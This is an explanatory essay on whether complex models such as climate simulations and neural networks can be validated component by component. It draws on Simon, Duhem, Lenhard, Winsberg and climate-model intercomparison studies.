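# Can complex models be validated when no component can be checked in isolation?

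## Validating a model part by part

A computer model is a program that people use to work out how something behaves, or to perform a task, when they have no more direct way. Climate models compute winds, clouds and ocean currents decades ahead. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, compute which word is likely to come next in a text. These programs have many interacting parts, and anyone relying on one has to ask whether it is accurate enough for the purpose.

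Engineers typically validate a complex model by checking its parts and how they connect, then inferring that the whole is sound. Some philosophers of science think this fails for the largest simulations. They argue that modelers adjust the parts to one another until the parts make sense only in combination, so only the combination can be accepted or rejected. Their view is a version of confirmation holism, the claim that evidence supports or counts against a whole set of assumptions, never one of them alone. The problem is more acute for large neural networks, including language models, because no engineer designed most of their parts. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who explain a network's behavior by the computations inside it, work on the assumption that they can still find and understand the parts. What counts as a part is disputed, so "component" here means any piece of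 a model that someone proposes to study as a unit, such as a sub-model for clouds or a single artificial neuron.

### Verification and validation

Engineers who build simulations distinguish verification from validation. *Concepts of Model Verification and Validation* (Thacker, Doebling and colleagues, 2004) sets out the usual definitions for Los Alamos National Laboratory, which needed to predict whether a steel vessel would contain an explosion. Verification is checking that a program correctly carries out the model its makers intended. Validation is checking how accurately the model represents the real world for its intended use. For the vessel, verification might mean running the code on a simpler problem whose exact solution is known, or dividing the steel into finer and finer cells until the computed strain stops changing. Validation means setting off a charge in a real vessel and comparing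 the measured strain with the predicted one. Verification should come first, because a mathematical error can make a wrong model's predictions match the measurements.

The reference to use is essential to the definition, because a model is accurate to some degree, about some quantities, over some range of conditions, and whether that suffices depends on the decision at hand. *Introduction to VVUQ* (2025), teaching material from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), gives the example of a traffic model. City planners deciding whether to build a road should test the model on rush-hour data rather than on data from a quiet Sunday morning. A model that passes only the Sunday test may still predict Sunday traffic well. Thacker and colleagues hold that a new purpose calls for a new validation and that, strictly speaking, one validates a range of calculations, never a complete model.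 This is already a difficulty for language models, which people use for translation, legal drafting, programming and many other purposes that their makers did not list in advance.

Modelers often adjust a model's parameters until the output of the whole model matches known measurements, which climate scientists call tuning and engineers call calibration. Thacker and colleagues count this as part of building the model, not as validation. They advise developers to finish their predictions before seeing the test results, because the temptation to adjust a sophisticated model toward the right answer is strong.

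### Watches and patients

If the vessel model disagrees with the explosion test, the fault might lie in the treatment of the steel, the bolted joints, the blast, or the fragments that strike the wall, and a test of the whole vessel may not show which. Agreement does not fully validate the model either, since an error in one sub-model can cancel an error in another. For both reasons, Thacker and colleagues recommend a hierarchy of tests. The lowest tier consists of "unit problems" that each involve a single piece of physics, such as how the wall material deforms under a very sudden load. The higher tiers cover components, then subsystems, then the complete vessel. Modelers test each model against its own experiment before combining it with others in the next tier.

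Modular validation means validating the parts of a model separately and inferring from them, and from how they connect, that the whole is sound. This is ordinary practice. The NPARC Alliance, whose guidance on simulating fluid flow appears on a NASA website, asks for a "building block" approach with experiments of increasing complexity. In *Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity*, the philosopher Johannes Lenhard (2016) treats modular validation as the standard account of how to validate a computational model, and he finds its reasoning expressed most clearly in a parable about watches.

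The parable comes from *The Architecture of Complexity*, by the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon (1962). Two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, make equally fine watches of about 1,000 parts each, and customers often phone them. Tempus builds each watch in one go, and whenever he puts down an unfinished one to answer the phone, it falls to pieces. Hora builds sub-assemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger sub-assembly, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. When he answers the phone, he loses only the sub-assembly he is working on, so he prospers while Tempus loses his shop.

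Simon put numbers on the difference. Let the chance of an interruption while a watchmaker adds any one part be 0.01. Tempus finishes a watch only if he adds 1,000 parts in a row undisturbed, which has a probability of 0.99^1000, or roughly 1 in 23,000. Hora must complete 111 assemblies per watch (100 small, 10 larger and the watch itself), but each takes ten steps, and he gets through ten steps undisturbed about nine times in ten. An interruption costs Tempus about 100 parts' worth of work on average and costs Hora about five. Putting these together gives

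(1/111) × (100/5) × (0.99^10 / 0.99^1000) ≈ 4,000,

so Tempus needs some 4,000 times as long per watch. The estimate is rough. It charges Hora five parts for every attempt, although most of his attempts run to the full ten, and an exact calculation from the same assumptions gives a ratio nearer 2,000. Either figure is enough to ruin Tempus.

Simon's parable is about how complex things are assembled, in biological evolution as well as in workshops. It applies to testing too, but only if a part behaves the same way inside the watch as it does on the bench. Hora can then rely on a bench test of a finished sub-assembly. If he had to file down its teeth to fit the neighboring parts, the test would no longer describe the part in use.

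Even when parts keep their character, inferring the behavior of the whole from them can be hard. Simon conceded that, given the parts and the laws of their interaction, "it is not a trivial matter to infer the properties of the whole", and that someone who believes in reduction in principle may have to be a holist in practice. Lenhard similarly concedes that simulation modules that each passed their own tests can interact in unpredicted ways once connected. His main and more serious charge is that kludges (fixes that make the whole work without a principled reason) and entrenchment (the dependence of later parts on earlier ones) gradually make the modules themselves less separate.

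Long before Simon's parable, the French physicist Pierre Duhem used a watchmaker to make nearly the opposite point in *Physical Theory and Experiment*. A physicist can get a prediction from a hypothesis only by adding other assumptions, including assumptions about how the instruments work. The Duhem problem is that if a hypothesis H and assumptions A₁ to Aₙ together imply an observation O, and O does not occur, then at least one of the premises is false, but logic alone does not determine which. Duhem thought a physicist with a failing theory was like a doctor, who cannot dissect the patient and has to guess the seat of the illness from disorders of the whole body. A watchmaker with a stopped watch, by contrast, can take out the wheels and examine them one by one.

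Two episodes from astronomy, compared in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, show that a failed prediction does not by itself reveal which assumption is wrong. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and blamed the assumption that there were only seven planets. Their search led to Neptune in 1846. When Mercury strayed from its predicted orbit, they postulated another planet, Vulcan, but it did not exist, and the error was in Newton's theory. Astronomers could tell the two cases apart only with further evidence, such as whether a telescope showed a planet where the calculation put one.

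Modular validation means collecting evidence about each part of a model before testing the whole. An engineer who has already tested the steel model and the joint model separately has fewer possible causes to investigate when the model of the whole vessel makes a wrong prediction. This works only to the extent that the parts can be tested separately and the results still hold after assembly.

### Neural networks and their parts

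A neural network is a large piece of arithmetic in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and produces another list, which it passes to the next. The units that produce these numbers are the neurons, and the number a neuron produces for a given input is its activation. A typical neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and replaces the sum with zero if it is negative:

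activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b).

Replacing negative numbers with zero is called ReLU. A language model's input is text converted to numbers, and its last layer gives a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. The activations change with each input, while the weights stay the same. Large models have billions of weights.

Training sets those weights automatically, starting from random values. In a procedure called gradient descent, the training program runs the network on examples, measures its error (the loss, L), and calculates how the loss would change if each weight w moved slightly. It then shifts every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, w ← w − η ∂L/∂w, where η sets the size of the step, and repeats the process many times. All the weights change together, and the best direction for each depends on the current values of the others.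 Developers usually then fine-tune the model, training it further on a narrower set of examples, for instance to make it follow instructions. Fine-tuning can change the same weights, so a finding about a component before fine-tuning may not hold afterward.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, observe that people specify how such models learn, but not what they learn. An engineer can verify that the program multiplies the right numbers in the right order, but usually can't verify that a particular neuron does what its makers intended, because they had no intention for it.

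The neuron looks like the natural component to study, much as a wheel is in a watch. Many neurons disappoint anyone who tries. They are "polysemantic", which means that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. A leading explanation is superposition, a network's storing of more features than it has neurons to hold them. A feature here is some property of the input, and Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give "is written in French" and "mentions a dog" as examples. In the simple models that they review, each feature has its own direction in the space of activations, and the layer holds the sum

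h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d,

where fᵢ is the strength of feature i on the current input and wᵢ is now its direction. A space of m dimensions has room for at most m directions at right angles to one another. With more features than that, some directions overlap, and an attempt to read off one feature picks up traces of others. The technical term for this is interference.

A network can tolerate interference between features if most of them are absent most of the time. For example, it can store two features in one number, h = f₁ − f₂, where French text raises h and mentions of dogs lower it. A ReLU applied to h recovers the French signal, and a ReLU applied to −h recovers the dog signal. The readings are distorted only when a French text mentions a dog, because the two signals partly cancel. If each feature appears independently in one text out of a hundred, this affects one in a hundred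 French readings. Shi and colleagues report the general result that, as features become rarer, the unexplained share of each feature's variance shrinks toward zero with a ReLU, while a purely linear readout always leaves at least half of it unexplained. Someone who examined only h would see it respond to both French and dogs, but would find nothing that the two have in common.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) points out that neurons with one role and neurons with many can sit in the same layer, perhaps because the network gives frequent or important features a neuron to themselves. A neuron can also have many roles without superposition. In a layer of two neurons, two features can lie at right angles and still each spread over both neurons, because the directions learned in training do not line up with the neurons. The clearest demonstrations of superposition come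 from toy models, small networks for which researchers choose the features themselves. Nobody has a list of the features in a large trained network, so researchers have to estimate them from its activations or weights. A direction across many neurons, or a piece of the weights, may then be a better unit to study than a single neuron.

### Four meanings of "checking a component"

Checking part of a model can mean any of four things, and a method that achieves one can fail at the next.

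Researchers may have located the part of a model responsible for a behavior without understanding how that part works. Duhem describes a physiologist who cuts one root of a spinal nerve to see whether some region of the body loses movement but keeps sensation. If it does, the physiologist has learned that movement there depends on that root, but not how the nerve fibers work. The counterpart in a neural network is ablation, removing or neutralizing a component to see what changes.

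Describing what a part does takes more evidence than describing when it is active. A researcher might find a direction that is active whenever the text is French and call it a French detector. That label can accurately describe when the direction is active but still mislead about its role, because, as Shi and colleagues note, the network may not use a feature that people can describe well. They therefore grade claims about features on six levels, from a feature's presence in the activations to an explanation of the network's computation. Barez and colleagues urge the same care in drawing conclusions from the presence of information in a network's activations.

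Checking whether a part is correct requires a standard that comes from outside the part. A model of steel has to match experiments on steel, and a square-root routine has to return square roots. A researcher could test the supposed French detector on texts in known languages and count its mistakes. But there is no specification requiring the network to contain a French detector, or giving the number of mistakes the rest of the network can absorb. Checking a part against a standard does not require a description of its inner workings. For example, an engineer can test a purchased pump against its data sheet without knowing what is inside.

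Modular validation aims to infer the behavior of the whole model from its parts. This requires knowing how the parts interact and having some assurance that no important part has been left out. Even a perfect score for a French detector would not be enough to predict how the model will reply to a French speaker, because the reply also depends on what every later layer does with the detector's output.

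## Why the parts of a simulation stop being separable

Modular validation depends on each part behaving the same way after assembly as before. In *Holism, Entrenchment, and the Future of Climate Model Pluralism* (2010), Lenhard and the philosopher Eric Winsberg argued that global climate models fail this condition. Climate scientists assemble these models from sub-models. Some represent large systems, such as the atmosphere and the ocean. Others are parameterizations, which are simplified formulas for processes too small for the model's grid to represent, such as cloud formation.

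O'Loughlin (2023), in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, sets out their reasoning in detail. Put into numbered steps, it runs roughly as follows:

1. The sub-models interact continually while the model runs, and developers design each new one around those already in place. Lenhard and Winsberg call this "fuzzy modularity".
2. Developers add kludges, which they fit to the model as it stands at the time and to the measures of performance they happen to be using.
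3. Later parts come to depend on earlier ones, kludges included, so developers can no longer change the earlier parts freely. This is entrenchment.
4. When all of this is true of a model, nobody can assess the merits of one sub-model independently of the others.
5. Therefore climate scientists lack analytic understanding of their models, which means that they cannot tell how far each sub-model contributes to the successes and failures of the whole.

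Lenhard and Winsberg see this as "a particularly vicious form of confirmation holism". They also cite projects comparing climate models that traced few errors to a source, although O'Loughlin interprets that record differently.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth step. The first three describe how people build climate models, and a model could fit all three to some extent while its makers still knew a good deal about each part. In a later paper on the erosion of modularity, Lenhard extended the argument to simulation in general and gave tuning a much larger role.

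### Parts that interact while the model runs

The sub-models of a climate model affect one another at each step of simulated time, so the model cannot run them one after another and combine the finished results. Clouds affect how much sunlight reaches the ground, the warmth of the ground affects how much water evaporates, and the water vapor affects the clouds. Lenhard and Winsberg wrote that the model's behavior comes from the interaction of the modules, "not the interaction of the results of the modules". Suppose scientists install a new cloud scheme and the model's response to aerosols (fine particles in the air) changes. On Lenhard and Winsberg's view, as O'Loughlin explains it, the scientists cannot tell whether the change comes from the new scheme's interaction with the chemistry sub-model, the vegetation sub-model or several sub-models at once.

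Lenhard gives a similar example from motor racing. In spring 2014, the Red Bull team knew that software was causing the poor performance of its Renault engine, but could not trace the problem to any particular parameter setting.

But interaction alone is a weak basis for holism. The wheels of a watch interact constantly too, and Duhem's watchmaker could still take them out and examine them. Scientists can also swap a single sub-model, rerun the whole model and see what changes. The result holds only for that version of the model, but it is evidence about a part. Fuzzy modularity has a second meaning that makes the parts harder to separate. Developers build and test each parameterization on the basis of those already in the model, and a sub-model shaped to suit its neighbors may not work well without them.

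### Tuning and errors that cancel

Much of this shaping happens through tuning, and Lenhard's main example is the cloud scheme. Climate scientists broadly agree on a model's dynamical core, the equations for large-scale motion and heat that come from established physics. They cannot treat clouds the same way, because cloud behavior depends on everything from molecules to air currents many kilometers across. So they write a scheme with adjustable parameters, typically more than two dozen, most of which have no clear physical meaning.

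Lenhard gives the simplified example of a parameter that controls how much moisture the air takes up. Modelers choose its value by running the whole model and looking at results such as average cloud cover in the tropics or rainfall in some region. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change acknowledged in a 2007 report, which Lenhard quotes, that parameterizations "have to be understood in the context of their host models".

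Modelers adjust one parameter while holding the others fixed, because searching over all of them at once would take far too much computing. The value they choose is good only in combination with the others. Every model also contains mistakes and gaps in knowledge. When modelers tune it toward realistic output, they make these faults offset one another, usually without being able to see which fault offsets which. Lenhard credits this point to Thorsten Mauritsen and colleagues, who described the tuning of a climate model in 2012.

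The problem arises even in a toy model with two parts. Suppose a quantity is the sum of contributions from two processes, A and B, whose true values are 3 and 5. The sub-model for A is faulty and gives 4. The modelers have good measurements of the total but none of A or B separately, so they tune B to 4, which gives the correct total of 8.

| | Truth | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Present conditions, after tuning | 3 + 5 = 8 | 4 + 4 = 8 |
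| Present conditions, after correcting A alone | 3 + 5 = 8 | 3 + 4 = 7 |
| Conditions that double A's contribution, original model | 6 + 5 = 11 | 8 + 4 = 12 |

The tuned model is exactly right in present conditions, although both of its parts are wrong. A scientist who finds and repairs the fault in A makes the total worse, and may well conclude that the repair was a mistake. Lenhard describes a similar case in climate modeling, where a new cloud scheme with a better theoretical basis needs years of development and then has to compete with a well-tuned predecessor. The last row is more worrying for anyone who relies on the forecasts. When conditions double A's contribution, A's excess also doubles while B's shortfall stays the same, so the two no longer cancel.

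The same arithmetic shows when modelers can separate the parts. If a and b are the present contributions of A and B, a measured total of 8 establishes only that a + b = 8, which 4 and 4 satisfy as well as 3 and 5. A second measurement, taken in the changed conditions, adds 2a + b = 11. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives a = 3, so b = 5. Modelers could therefore work out the parts from tests of the whole if they had measurements in sufficiently different conditions and knew how each part responds to them. They could also measure A directly. With two dozen parameters and a limited record of past climates, they may have neither option. In that case, the holism results from a shortage of evidence, which is worse for some models than for others.

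If the contributions of A and B multiply instead of adding, how much A contributes to the error depends on which part is corrected first. With true values of 3 for A and 5 for B, the correct output is 15, but the model uses 4 for both and gives 16. Correcting A first lowers the output from 16 to 12, a drop of 4. Correcting B first raises it to 20, and correcting A then lowers it to 15, a drop of 5. Analytic understanding, taken strictly, requires a single figure for A's contribution, and there isn't one. Yet someone who knew all these numbers would understand the model completely, so the strict standard is higher than scientists need to find and fix a faulty part.

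Lenhard argues that this also happens outside climate science and in fields with strong theory. In chemistry, the Schrödinger equation describes the electrons in a molecule, but solving it directly takes too much computation for most molecules of interest. Chemists instead use density functional theory, which works with the overall density of the electrons and a formula, the functional, that turns this density into an energy. Functionals with few parameters succeeded in simpler cases involving crystals but were not accurate enough for chemistry. Around 1990, functionals with many adjusted parameters changed that, and by Lenhard's account the theory is now the most widely used in scientific practice. However, chemists find it hard, if not impossible, to reconstruct why a heavily adjusted functional succeeds. Lenhard adds that the form of a functional can't be judged adequate or inadequate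 until its parameters have been set.

The chemical case, however, supports a weaker conclusion than the climate case. The parameters inside a functional make sense only together, but chemists can still test the finished functional as a unit, on molecules that they did not use to set it. More generally, tuning a sub-model against its own data makes its inner parameters inseparable, but people can still test the sub-model and reuse it in another program. Tuning several sub-models against the output of the whole simulation is what damages modular validation.

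### Kludges and software engineering

Lenhard's other reason that the parts stop being separable is the kludge. He draws on the philosopher Andy Clark, who observed in 1987 that the same item can be a kludge in a large system and a perfectly good part of a smaller one. Whether a fix is sound therefore depends on the system around it, so nobody can judge it by examining the fix alone.

Lenhard saw an example while visiting an engineering laboratory. The engineers were simulating an absorption column, a large steel structure for chemical processing, and part of their simulation was proprietary software whose code they could not read. People in the field knew that this code was poor, so the engineers altered their own code to compensate. They had no good theoretical reason for the alterations, but these made the whole simulation run as expected in known cases. If the supplier ever repaired the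 package, the alterations would be correcting an error that no longer existed, just as B does in the toy model after someone repairs A.

According to Lenhard, hurricane researchers often take a general-purpose atmosphere model from a trusted center and add their own hurricane modules. They typically do not know exactly how the center tuned its model, so they design the new modules to compensate for whatever unwanted behavior they encounter.

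Lenhard admits that published examples are hard to find, because kludging does not count as good practice. Apart from the laboratory visit, he relies on the testimony of software developers such as Brian Foote and Joseph Yoder, who call the most common software architecture a "big ball of mud". This evidence makes it believable that kludges are widespread, but it does not show how much of any given model's output depends on them.

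Newman (2016), in *Epistemic Opacity, Confirmation Holism and Technical Debt*, blames the problem on modelers' failure to adopt sound software engineering, and so rejects the view that holism is inescapable in complex simulations. "Technical debt" is a programmers' term for the extra work that shortcuts create later. If Newman is right, modelers don't have to fill their programs with kludges, and by avoiding them they can also avoid much of the entrenchment that kludges cause.

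Lenhard concedes that nothing in principle prevents modelers from keeping their code clean, and he cites the "clean code" movement of Robert Martin, a software developer who advises programmers not to let in the first kludge. Foote and Yoder likewise think that sustained refactoring, or reorganizing code without changing what it does, can keep a system's structure from deteriorating. But in practice, Lenhard argues, scientists write software on tight schedules and for requirements that keep changing, and when a borrowed module doesn't work as expected, they usually adapt the parts around it instead of working out what is wrong with it.

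Better engineering would remove many alterations like those around the absorption column, but it would not by itself fix the toy model. A and B could be tidy, well-documented modules with a clean interface between them and still give 4 and 4. Good records would help, though, because a scientist who repaired A would see that someone had tuned B against the old version and would know to retune B.

### Parts that others depend on

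A kludge matters more once other parts rely on it. Lenhard and Winsberg took the idea of entrenchment from the philosopher William Wimsatt, who applied it to evolution. Wimsatt and Schank (2004), in *Generative Entrenchment, Modularity and Evolvability*, picture a developing organism as a network of points, with arrows running from each point to those it affects. The generative entrenchment of a point is the size of everything downstream of it. The simplest measure is the number of other points reachable by following the arrows.

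In the simplest models that Wimsatt and Schank discuss, the chance that changing a part will be an improvement falls exponentially with the number of other parts that depend on it. Suppose each dependent part independently has a 90 percent chance of tolerating a change. The chance that all n of them tolerate it is 0.9ⁿ, which is 81 percent for two parts and only about 12 percent for twenty. The same reasoning applies when a programmer alters a routine that twenty others use.

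Wimsatt and Schank also ran simulations. Stuart Kauffman had earlier simulated populations of small gene-control networks under mutation and selection, and found that random connections had replaced about 45 percent of the good ones after 1,000 generations. Every connection in his simulations counted equally toward an organism's fitness. Wimsatt and Schank instead attached a larger penalty to losing a connection with more downstream of it. Their networks also lost about half of the good connections, but almost all of the losses were among the less entrenched ones. The direction of this result is unsurprising, since they had built in the larger penalties, but it is more interesting that a slightly larger penalty strongly protected a connection.

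Entrenchment makes part of a simulation model hard to change, but not necessarily hard to understand. The width of railroad tracks, for example, is deeply entrenched but easy to understand. Lenhard connects the two problems by describing simulation models as historical objects. A kludge makes sense only if you know the circumstances in which someone wrote it. Once people forget those circumstances, later developers can hardly work out what the code is for, and they add further kludges around it. Entrenchment therefore threatens understanding mainly where records are poor, so Newman's complaint about engineering practice applies here as well.

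Entrenchment is not permanent. O'Loughlin notes that climate scientists sometimes rewrite large parts of a model's code. Wimsatt and Schank expect modularity to reduce entrenchment, because fewer parts then depend on one another. In *Engineering Design Principles in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), Wimsatt describes one form of modularity as being able to change some parts of a system while leaving the organization of the rest intact. Whether a model stays modular in this sense depends partly on its developers, because each kludge that crosses the boundary between two modules adds a dependency between them.

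### Whether verification can come first

Lenhard thinks tuning also upsets the usual order, in which modelers verify that the program carries out the intended model before they validate the model against data. A cloud scheme has no definite content until its parameters have values, and modelers find those values by comparing the model's output with observations. So they need the data before they can complete the verification.

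Winsberg had already reached a similar conclusion by a different argument, which Jebeile and Ardourel (2019) summarize in *Verification & Validation of Simulations against Holism*. When equations are complex and nonlinear (effects are not simply proportional to causes), modelers can rarely prove that a program's output is close to the exact solution. They gain confidence from a combination of theory, mathematics, physical intuition and agreement with known results, so simulation results, in Winsberg's words, "are sanctioned all at once".

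The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) adds that modelers sometimes choose equations partly because they cancel errors in the method of calculation. Suppose the true value is again 8, the exact solution of the chosen equations is 9, and calculating on a coarse grid lowers the result by 1. The program then gives the right answer. A finer grid brings the output closer to the exact solution, which is the aim of verification, but further from the true value.

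Margaret Morrison, in *Reconstructing Reality* (2015), rejects Winsberg's premise that the mathematical side of verification is weak. That numerical methods have gone wrong in the past does not make them inherently unreliable, she argues, and Winsberg ignores the systematic techniques that practitioners have developed. One of these is the method of manufactured solutions, which tests a program on a problem whose answer the tester chose in advance. Take the nonlinear equation du/dt = −u², and choose u = sin t as the answer. Sin t does not satisfy the equation as it stands, but it does satisfy

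du/dt = −u² + cos t + sin² t.

The tester runs the program on this modified equation, starting from u = 0. If the output does not approach sin t as the time steps get smaller, there is a mistake somewhere in the program or the method.

Jebeile and Ardourel support Morrison's case with two properties that mathematicians can establish without any data. A numerical method is consistent if the error it makes in a single step vanishes as the grid gets finer, and it is stable if its output stays within fixed bounds. For linear problems, Peter Lax's theorem guarantees that a consistent method converges to the exact solution if and only if it is stable. The theorem does not cover climate models, because their equations are nonlinear. Morrison concedes that errors from the grid are particularly hard to estimate, and that verification and validation are not completely independent. Like the holists,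 she worries that if the two steps are mixed, errors may cancel and give "the right answer for the wrong reason" (Kadowaki 2022, *Challenges in the Epistemology of Large-Scale Simulation*). She and the holists disagree about how often modelers can keep the steps apart.

Jebeile and Ardourel think that formal methods make this possible more and more often. These are techniques that use logic to prove that a program has some specified property for every possible input, where a test covers only the inputs that someone tries. They illustrate the idea with a short program that calculates n to the power m. It starts with r = 1 and i = m, and as long as i is not zero, it multiplies r by n and reduces i by 1. The proof relies on an equation that remains true throughout:

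r × nⁱ = nᵐ.

The program can be proved correct without any measurement. The equation r × nⁱ = nᵐ is true at the start, because r is 1 and i is m. Each pass multiplies r by n and removes one factor of n from nⁱ, so the product stays the same. The program stops when i is 0, which leaves r = nᵐ, the required answer.

Engineers have applied formal methods to much larger programs. Jebeile and Ardourel report that an analyzer called Astrée proved that the primary flight control software of the Airbus A340, which has 132,000 lines of code, has no run-time errors such as division by zero. Their main example is ADCIRC, a model that the US Army Corps of Engineers uses to study storm surges from hurricanes. It represents the coast and sea floor as a mesh of more than a million triangles. John Baugh and Alper Altuntas (2018) used a tool called Alloy to look for violations of the model's rules. Alloy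 searches every case up to a size that the user sets. They checked, for example, that no two regions of the mesh are joined only at a single corner, as well as the conditions under which a triangle changes from dry to wet.

The ADCIRC work shows that formal methods can help verify a complex, nonlinear model. It does not show that the computed surge heights are close to the exact solution of the equations, the kind of guarantee Winsberg thought modelers lacked. Jebeile and Ardourel describe the verification as at least partial. They cite a 2017 survey of 283 people who work with simulations, in which 21.2 percent used formal methods for verification and 35.8 percent used systematic trial and error, though some respondents may have counted ordinary software tools as formal methods. Modelers in defense, healthcare and business were more likely to use formal methods, while those in science and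 engineering leaned toward trial and error.

Jebeile and Ardourel conclude that simulations range from separable to entangled, depending largely on whether the field demands proof of safety. They grant that Winsberg is right about climate science. They also quote a 2018 book in which he accepts that the standard framework is "more or less applicable" in some engineering contexts, such as nuclear weapons safety.

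They also answer Lenhard directly. Modelers may go back and forth between the program and the data while they search for parameter values, but once they have fixed the values, they can verify the finished program without relying on the data. This seems correct, and it refutes the claim that verification and validation can never be separated. But it doesn't affect the argument about sub-models. A formal proof could establish beyond doubt that the toy program takes 4 from A and 4 from B and adds them to make 8, but the program would still contain both compensating errors, because they are in the model its makers wrote down. When a prediction fails, formal methods can usefully rule out the program as the cause, but any of the physical assumptions could still be wrong.

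Kadowaki defends Winsberg against these critics by rejecting two claims that the debate tends to conflate: the descriptive claim that scientists can separate verification from validation in all the simulations of interest, and the prescriptive claim that they must do so to get justified results. A survey of about two decades of galaxy formation programs did not find the steady accumulation of verification tests expected if astrophysicists followed the standard framework. Researchers had designed some of the tests to explore what different programs could do, as well as to confirm that one program was accurate. Kadowaki argues that in suitable circumstances evidence about the numerical method and evidence about the physics can support each other. If so, entanglement is less damaging than Morrison fears, because scientists can sometimes build a good case for a simulation without first separating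 the two kinds of evidence.

### A matter of degree

Lenhard accepts that holism comes in degrees and calls it a "pernicious tendency", but he does not claim that the standard framework breaks down altogether. In the abstract of his 2016 draft, he wrote that modularity "degenerates", which he softened to "tends to degenerate" in the published version. How far it degenerates in a given model depends on how much of the model people tuned against the output of the whole, and on how many of its parts they can measure separately. Climate models seem to fall in the middle, since O'Loughlin, Li and colleagues (2025) write that scientists can sometimes attribute the models' successes and failures to specific components. Neural networks look like a more extreme case at first sight, because training adjusts every weight to reduce the error of the whole.

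Lenhard concludes that where modularity has eroded, performance tests become "the main handle for confirmation". These tests compare the whole model's behavior with what people know about the real system. In the toy model, a test in present conditions will never expose the errors in A and B, because the modelers tuned B to pass that test, but a test in conditions that double A's contribution will expose them. Climate scientists can look for such conditions in the past, but they most want to know about conditions decades ahead, which no one can measure yet.

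## What climate modelers have been able to diagnose

Climate scientists have tried for decades to trace their models' errors to particular sub-models, so the holist claim can be compared with their record. Lenhard and Winsberg cited part of that record themselves, and their largest example is the Atmospheric Model Intercomparison Project (AMIP), which began in 1989. Thirty-one groups, virtually all those in the world with an atmosphere model, ran their models with the same observed sea temperatures and sea ice and submitted the same variables in the same format. The organizers hoped the comparison would show how well individual sub-models performed. When they reviewed the project about ten years later, they conceded that it had revealed errors nobody could account for.

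The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), which compares models that join an atmosphere to an ocean, began with a similar aim. According to Lenhard and Winsberg, that aim had almost disappeared from the proposals by the third phase. The Aqua-Planet Experiment simplified the problem by giving every model a planet covered with water, but its scientists also postponed explaining why the models differed. O'Loughlin points out that these three projects are nearly all of Lenhard and Winsberg's empirical evidence.

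### Too many differences at once

O'Loughlin objects that this evidence does not match the claim. The claim is that scientists cannot analyze a single climate model because of its kludges and entrenched parts, but the evidence comes from comparisons of dozens of models, and such comparisons could fail for other reasons. In 1979 the climate scientist Stephen Schneider proposed a "first law of climate modeling", which says that to understand cause and effect, modelers should change no more than one thing in a model at a time. AMIP's models differed in many ways at once, and nobody had planned the differences. If two models differ in ten sub-models, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to combine their parts, and comparing the two models gives results for only two of those combinations.

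Knowledge about the models was also scattered. No one person knows everything about how a large climate model was built, and what a team learns while tuning its model mostly stays at its institution. Even if every team had fully understood its own model, the teams together would have struggled to explain why 31 models disagreed. The AMIP record therefore fits this more ordinary explanation as well as it fits the holist one.

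Scientists have been better able to diagnose differences in model output when they compared fewer models or made fewer changes. In 1983 James Hansen and colleagues at NASA recorded how each single change to their model's physics affected its output. In 2014 Giovanni Pitari and colleagues compared four models of the effects of spraying sulfur dioxide into the stratosphere to cool the planet. Only three included chemical reactions on the surfaces of the resulting particles. The team could explain, reaction by reaction, why the fourth model's ozone loss and polar temperatures differed.

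In a third example, Sengupta and Boyle, working within AMIP in 1997, examined four models that descended from the same code. Differences in how the models treated land and radiation seemed to affect their errors more than differences in how they treated convective clouds, which form in rising humid air. Three of the four used the same convective cloud scheme, and the scientists first guessed that those three would make similar errors, but a statistical comparison of the error patterns grouped the models differently.

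O'Loughlin charges Lenhard and Winsberg with inconsistency because they admit that scientists tracked down some errors. This admission contradicts the radical reading of their view, on which nobody will ever be able to say where a climate model's successes and failures come from. But the abstract of *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism* (2010) calls analytic understanding "either extremely difficult or even impossible". A few successful diagnoses refute "impossible" but are compatible with "extremely difficult".

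His remaining objection is that analytic understanding is an obscure notion. Lenhard and Winsberg refer to "the extent to which" each sub-model contributes, but they give no example of a diagnosis that would count as analytic understanding. The cases below matter partly because they show what scientists can establish about that extent.

### Replacing simulated clouds with observed ones

Gleckler, Randall and colleagues (1995), in *Cloud-radiative effects on implied oceanic energy transports*, used the AMIP results of 15 models to study how much heat the ocean would have to carry. The models had no working ocean, because AMIP supplied the sea temperatures. But each model did calculate how much heat entered the sea surface at every latitude, and this implies a flow of heat within the ocean:

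T(φ) = 2πa² ∫ [N(φ′) − α] cos φ′ dφ′, summed from the South Pole to latitude φ.

Here a is the Earth's radius, N is the net heat entering the ocean at each latitude, and α is the average of N over the whole ocean. Any surplus heat that enters the ocean south of a given latitude must flow north across it. Estimates from observations suggest that the ocean carries more than a million billion watts toward the pole in each hemisphere. In many of the models, ocean heat in much of the Southern Hemisphere flowed north, away from the pole.

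The team suspected clouds, because models in an earlier comparison had differed considerably in how clouds affected sunlight. If a model's tropical clouds reflect too much sunlight, the tropical ocean absorbs too little heat, which leaves little to export. The team tested this by replacing each model's figures for the clouds' effect on sunlight with satellite measurements and recalculating the heat transport. In most of the models, the southern flow then ran toward the pole, as it should.

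This is a good test because the suspicion implied a result that might not have occurred. However, the team made the substitution in the finished output without rerunning the models with better clouds, so the test did not show how the rest of each model would have responded. A model's clouds also depend on its winds, humidity and temperatures as well as its cloud scheme, so the test implicated a simulated process but not a specific sub-model.

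Later work complicated the diagnosis. In 1998 James Hack found that a new version of one American model implied a more realistic heat transport than the old version largely because it had less evaporation in the tropics. Gleckler (2004), in *On the Sensitivity of Atmospheric Model Implied Ocean Heat Transport*, returned to the question with 17 newer models, this time correcting separately for the sunlight reaching the sea surface and for evaporation, which removes heat from it. Many models had too little sunlight and too much evaporation in the tropics, and the implied transport was very sensitive to both.

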